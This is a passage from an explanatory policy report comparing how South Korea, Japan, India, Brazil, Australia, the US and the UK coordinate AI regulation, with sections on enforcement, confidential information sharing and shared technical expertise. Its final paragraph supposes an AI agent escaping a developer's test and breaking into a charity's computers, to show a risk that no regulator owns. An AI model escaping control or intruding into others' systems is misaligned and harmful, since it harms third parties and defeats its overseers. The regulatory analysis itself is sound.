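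Of these countries, South Korea has gone furthest in writing this arrangement into law. When the president's committee recommends a change to laws or practices, the public body concerned must prepare a plan to carry it out. The science ministry enforces the duties on AI companies, including the safety duties for models above the compute threshold. A company in a regulated field can often meet its duties by showing that it took equivalent steps under another law, so a medical software firm need not prove the same thing twice. The penalties are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would matter less to a large developer than the bad publicity, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

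Japan's coordinating body is powerful inside government because the prime minister chairs it and every other minister is a member. Japan's AI law requires companies to cooperate, and officials can investigate serious violations of people's rights and offer guidance. If a company ignores the guidance, officials have to use other laws, such as those on privacy or copyright. This approach probably works better in Japan than it would elsewhere, because Japanese companies often follow informal advice from ministries, and it is less certain that a Californian developer would.

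India's guidelines leave enforcement to existing bodies, such as the central bank for lenders. A proposed governance group, advised by an expert committee, would bring these bodies together with ministries. India also has an AI Safety Institute that works through a network of universities and other partners. None of this imposes obligations on developers, though India has binding rules on some narrower matters, such as labels for AI-generated content.

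Under Brazil's AI bill, sectoral regulators would keep the lead in their own fields, and a permanent council would help them cooperate. The data protection authority would coordinate the system and regulate AI in any field that has no regulator. The Chamber of Deputies still has to approve the bill before it can go to the president, and deputies can change it.

In December 2025 Australia's government dropped a plan for compulsory "guardrails" for high-risk AI and decided to rely on existing laws, with a new AI safety institute to advise ministers and regulators. The Medicare breach of June 2026 exposed weaknesses in this approach. A central body with a staffed contact point could have passed OpenAI's late email to the right officials without new legislation, but a law would be needed to make developers report such breaches promptly.

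In the United States, Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" approach in comments to the Commerce Department in June 2023. NIST or a similar agency would provide technical advice as the hub, and the regulators of medicines, banking and other fields would make the rules. Google offered this as an alternative to a "Department of AI", and the plan would have suited the company because the hub would have had no power over it. NIST's CAISI already does part of the hub's work, but no statute requires regulators to use its findings. Several of the federal bills of 2026 would go much further than Google's proposal by giving a central body direct authority over frontier developers.

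### Duplicated requests and confidential files

A central body can save work for both regulators and companies. If 13 regulators each questioned six developers separately, they would have 78 relationships to maintain. With a central body between them, there would be 19, one for each regulator and each developer. The central body saves no work if it only forwards each regulator's questions, so its staff have to combine the questions and keep the answers for the next regulator that asks.

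British law limits this kind of information sharing. FCA staff commit a crime if they disclose confidential information about a company, unless the company consents or a legal exception applies. Ofcom, the ICO and the competition authority work under similar restrictions. These rules exist because companies would be much less open with a regulator that shared their confidential information. UK AISI also learns a great deal under confidentiality agreements, and a developer that let it examine an unreleased model may not have agreed to let it share the results with the FCA.

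Regulators can avoid some of this without sharing files. The FCA could tell the medical regulator that a model seems to mix up people who have two surnames, without naming the bank or its customers. The medical regulator could then run its own test. To let regulators share more, such as the developer's internal test results, Parliament would need to create a legal route and say who may use the information and for what. Australian regulators, who have a voluntary forum much like Britain's, and Brazil's proposed council would face the same difficulty unless their laws provided such a route.

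### Uneven expertise and risks that nobody owns

Coordination doesn't improve a small regulator's ability to test models. Britain's equality commission may be the first to hear of a discriminatory recruitment tool, but it has far fewer engineers than Ofcom. The government could lend it a team from UK AISI or a shared unit for a few weeks, which would cost less than giving each regulator its own team. The commission's lawyers would still have to decide what counts as discrimination, so someone on the team would need to be able to explain the test results to them in plain terms.

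Sharing staff means deciding whose work comes first. If UK AISI's best engineers were busy testing a new model for hacking skills, a regulator's request about job applicants with Spanish names would probably wait. A central body needs either some staff reserved for regulators' cases or a limit on how long regulators must wait, like the EU's 30-day limit for information requests.

The hardest cases are those that no regulator has a reason to take up. For example, an agent might escape from a developer's test in London and break into a small charity's computers. The police can investigate a crime, the National Cyber Security Centre can give advice, and the ICO can act if the agent saw personal data, but none of them supervises the test. Under Brazil's bill, the data protection authority might have to take the case because nobody else could, though its privacy lawyers would need a lot of help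 to understand how the agent escaped.
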